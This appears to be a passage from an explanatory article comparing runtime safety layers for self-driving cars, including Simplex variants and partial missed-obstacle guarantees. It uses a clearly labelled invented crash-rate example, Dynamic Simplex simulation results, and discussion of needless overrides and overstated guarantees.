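Engineers can extend the partial guarantee one fault class at a time. Bansal and colleagues point out that engineers can calculate in advance how each hardware or software change will affect the guarantee.

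Synergistic Simplex suits a developer whose cars make too many needless stops, if their lane detection is reliable and its errors rarely coincide with missed obstacles. Requests for a new plan work only if the planner accepts outside constraints and responds before the car has to brake.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the trade-off works. Suppose a fleet of cars has 6 missed-obstacle faults, 2 other perception faults and 2 control faults per million kilometres. Without a safety layer, half of the faults in each group would cause a crash, so the fleet would have 5 crashes over that distance.

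Let h be the probability that a needless override causes a crash, for example because the car behind cannot stop in time. Assume that each safety layer prevents every crash from the faults it covers and that its justified overrides cause none.

| Design | Faults not covered | Needless overrides | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Missed-obstacle guarantee | 4 | 100 | 2 + 100h |
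| Full replacement, shared perception | 8 | 50 | 4 + 50h |
| Full replacement, own verified obstacle detection | 2 | 400 | 1 + 400h |

Full replacement with its own detection causes the most needless overrides because its monitor checks the car's path against everything a cautious detector finds. If the backup controller can only brake, the car stops for many obstacles that the main controller was about to steer around. Under the missed-obstacle guarantee, those obstacles don't trigger an override as long as the main software has listed them.

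Both designs prevent crashes from missed obstacles. Full replacement with its own detection also covers the 2 control faults, which prevents 1 more crash, but it adds 300 needless overrides. It is therefore safer than the missed-obstacle guarantee only if h is below 1 in 300.

If h is between 1 in 300 and 3 in 100, the missed-obstacle guarantee gives the fewest crashes. Above 3 in 100, its needless overrides cause more crashes than it prevents, and the fleet is safer without any of these safety layers. Full replacement with shared perception is never the best choice here, because it leaves all 6 missed-obstacle faults uncovered.

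### Changing the fault mix

In the next table, the total is still 10 faults, but their kinds are different. It gives the expected crashes per million kilometres for two values of h, one below the threshold of 1 in 300 and one above it.

| Missed obstacles / other perception / control | h | Missed-obstacle guarantee | Replacement, shared perception | Replacement, own detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
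| 6 / 2 / 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 | 4.05 | 1.4 |
| 6 / 2 / 2 | 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 / 2 / 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.05 | 1.4 |
| 2 / 2 / 6 | 1 in 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 / 6 / 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.05 | 3.4 |
| 2 / 6 / 2 | 1 in 100 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

When control faults are the most common, full replacement is better even with shared perception, because the main software has usually listed the obstacle and the monitor can detect that the car is about to hit it. When other perception faults are the most common, every design leaves at least 3 of the original 5 crashes. The developer then needs a verified check for those faults more than a different way of taking control.

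If there were no control faults, full replacement with its own detection would prevent no more crashes than the missed-obstacle guarantee and would make four times as many needless overrides.

A real detector would not cover every missed obstacle. Suppose that a third of the missed obstacles in the original mix are outside its conditions, perhaps because they are crossing the road or reflect too little light. The two designs that use the detector would each have 1 more crash per million kilometres. The threshold between them would stay at 1 in 300, but the missed-obstacle guarantee would be better than no safety layer only if h were below 2 in 100.

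The papers on Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex do not report how often each kind of fault occurs, so engineers would have to measure this for their own vehicles.

### Combining the designs

A fleet can use a missed-obstacle guarantee together with a Simplex monitor that reads the main software's object list and covers control faults. In the original mix, this leaves only the 2 other perception faults uncovered. If the needless overrides from the two systems don't overlap and total 150, the expected number of crashes is 1 + 150h, which is lower than with the missed-obstacle guarantee alone if h is below 1 in 50.

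For any h above zero, the combination also has fewer expected crashes than full replacement with its own detection. However, the invented numbers leave out one advantage of full replacement. Suppose the main software lists a parked vehicle in the right place but reports that it is driving away. The vehicle counts as detected under the missed-obstacle guarantee, and the Simplex monitor uses the wrong speed, so the car may not brake in time with either one. A monitor that uses only its own detector could still stop the car.

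Combining designs is worthwhile when several fault classes matter, each has its own verified check, and the responses are compatible. The vertical-landing design described earlier, for example, combines a perception check with a takeover of low-level control. Two layers rarely conflict if both only brake. A backup controller that steers is harder to combine with a missed-obstacle guarantee, because it might swerve around a listed vehicle into an obstacle that only the second detector has found. Engineers would have to give the backup controller the second detector's output and prove that it avoids those obstacles too.

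The invented example also shows when lane information is worth its risk. Suppose Synergistic Simplex replaces 60 of the 100 needless stops with harmless throttle releases, but in 1 of every 20 missed-obstacle faults, a lane error prevents it from braking. The expected number of crashes changes from 2 + 100h to 2.15 + 40h, so lane information reduces crashes only if h is above 1 in 400. On quiet streets, where a sudden stop is nearly harmless, using lane information would make the journey smoother but the car slightly less safe.

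### Measuring the risk of a needless override

The choice depends heavily on h, which varies with speed, traffic and how hard the car brakes, so one design may be best in a city and another on a motorway.

Engineers could estimate h by counting the crashes that follow needless overrides. If 900 needless overrides in a row caused no crash, they could be about 95% confident that h was below 1 in 300. At 400 needless overrides per million kilometres, a fleet would reach 900 in 2.25 million kilometres, far less than the 275 million miles needed to compare fatality rates. The estimate would hold only for similar roads and braking.

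Engineers first have to define "needless". Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment that did this for Auto GCAS. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A similar test for cars could establish when attentive drivers brake for an obstacle.

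Hobbs and colleagues also suggest measuring how long the safety layer stays in control, how far it changes the command, and how much freedom it leaves the main controller, because two designs with the same number of overrides can have very different effects. For example, releasing the throttle for a second is much less dangerous than an emergency stop.

The acceptable balance also depends on the alternatives. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays people by a few seconds, and they can usually take the stairs, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing it on someone. In a fighter aircraft, a false alarm can ruin a mission, so Auto GCAS has to keep them rare. It also lets the pilot choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, which reduces both protection and nuisance recoveries.

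### Would full replacement make the vehicle too limited?

A vehicle that often falls back on a simple controller may be safe but of little use. In the invented example, a taxi that drives 100,000 kilometres a year would make 40 needless stops under full replacement with its own detection and 10 under the missed-obstacle guarantee. If a person had to release the car after each stop, the operator might switch the system off or abandon the service.

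Supporters of full replacement can reply that the backup controller does not have to stay in charge. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Dynamic Simplex*, using the CARLA simulator. Their main controller was a neural network that drove with three cameras. The backup was CARLA's autopilot, which was slower and got information such as traffic sign positions from the simulator. They ran each of five configurations 30 times on each of four tracks, then repeated the tests with intermittent camera faults and with faults that lasted for the rest of the run.

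The table gives the number of runs, out of 120, in which the car failed to complete the track. The last column gives the median travel time on the motorway track without camera faults.

| Configuration | Failed runs, no camera fault | Failed runs, temporary faults | Failed runs, permanent fault | Motorway time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 32 | 34 | 72 | 291 s |
| Backup controller alone | 30 | 30 | 30 | 607 s |
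| One-way Simplex | 31 | 30 | 31 | 565 s |
| Two-way, looking one step ahead | 3 | 21 | 33 | 427 s |
| Two-way, planning further ahead | 1 | 3 | 6 | 362 s |

One-way Simplex, which kept the backup controller in charge after a takeover, was almost as slow on the motorway as the backup controller alone. The version that planned ahead before returning control recovered about three-quarters of the time that one-way Simplex had lost there relative to the main controller, and about two-thirds on a track with a tunnel and city streets. The main controller was faster on the motorway, but at least half of its runs there included a collision.

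The results for individual tracks show how much the success of replacement depends on the backup controller. In a busy city centre without camera faults, the main controller failed all 30 runs and one-way Simplex failed none. On a suburban track, the main controller failed only once, but the backup controller and one-way Simplex both failed every time.

Luo and colleagues combined route completion and collisions into one score, so a failed run was not necessarily a crash. The backup controller's median of 0.58 on the suburban track could mean that it got stuck early or that it hit something later. Their account of the permanent camera fault is inconsistent. They write that the main controller collided in every case, but their graph shows it completing 25 of the 30 suburban runs.

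Returning control too soon caused failures that one-way switching avoided. With a permanent camera fault, the version that looked only one step ahead failed 10 runs in the city centre and 8 on the motorway, while one-way Simplex failed none on either track. The better version simulated possible future weather, traffic and camera faults before returning control, and it penalised frequent switching. With 500 simulations, each decision took just under a second, which was acceptable because the backup controller was driving in the meantime.

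Luo and colleagues also prohibited returning control at junctions, on roundabouts and during lane changes. Without these rules, the better version was slightly faster on the motorway, but its failures there rose from 0 to 4 out of 30.

These results support the claim that two-way switching can recover much of the lost performance, but they do not show that it can do so with a Simplex guarantee. The backup controller had no safety proof. A neural network trained on simulated drives estimated each controller's speed and collision risk, and the switching rule weighed speed against risk, so it could accept some extra risk for more speed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not verifiable, although engineers could add a verified check that forces a takeover.

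A design with a guarantee would need a separate proof for its return rule, like the one in SOTER. That proof would make returns less frequent, so the vehicle would probably recover less speed than in these simulations.

### Could people mistake a partial guarantee for overall safety?

The objection to partial guarantees is that buyers, regulators and even engineers may hear "guaranteed" and forget the conditions. In the invented example, the missed-obstacle guarantee prevents 3 of the 5 crashes. The other 2 still happen, along with any that needless overrides cause. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that machines are perfect, then quickly lose trust when the machines make errors. An overstated guarantee could therefore lead drivers to pay too little attention before the first publicised crash and to switch off a useful system after it.

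Defenders of partial guarantees can reply that full replacement has the same problem, but it is less visible. The proof for full replacement covers any fault in the main controller but assumes accurate information about the surroundings. A manufacturer that offers a guarantee against missed obstacles has to name the fault, the minimum obstacle height and the maximum speed, and an independent laboratory can test each one. The manufacturer can also publish the rate of crashes from faults that the guarantee does not cover.

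Even with clear wording, developers may still be tempted to release the main software earlier because a safety layer is there to catch its mistakes. In the invented example, the guarantee leaves 4 faults per million kilometres uncovered. If less testing let that number rise to 10, the fleet would have 5 crashes, as many as it had without the safety layer, even if needless overrides caused none. Developers can avoid this by requiring the main software to pass the same tests with the safety layer switched off.
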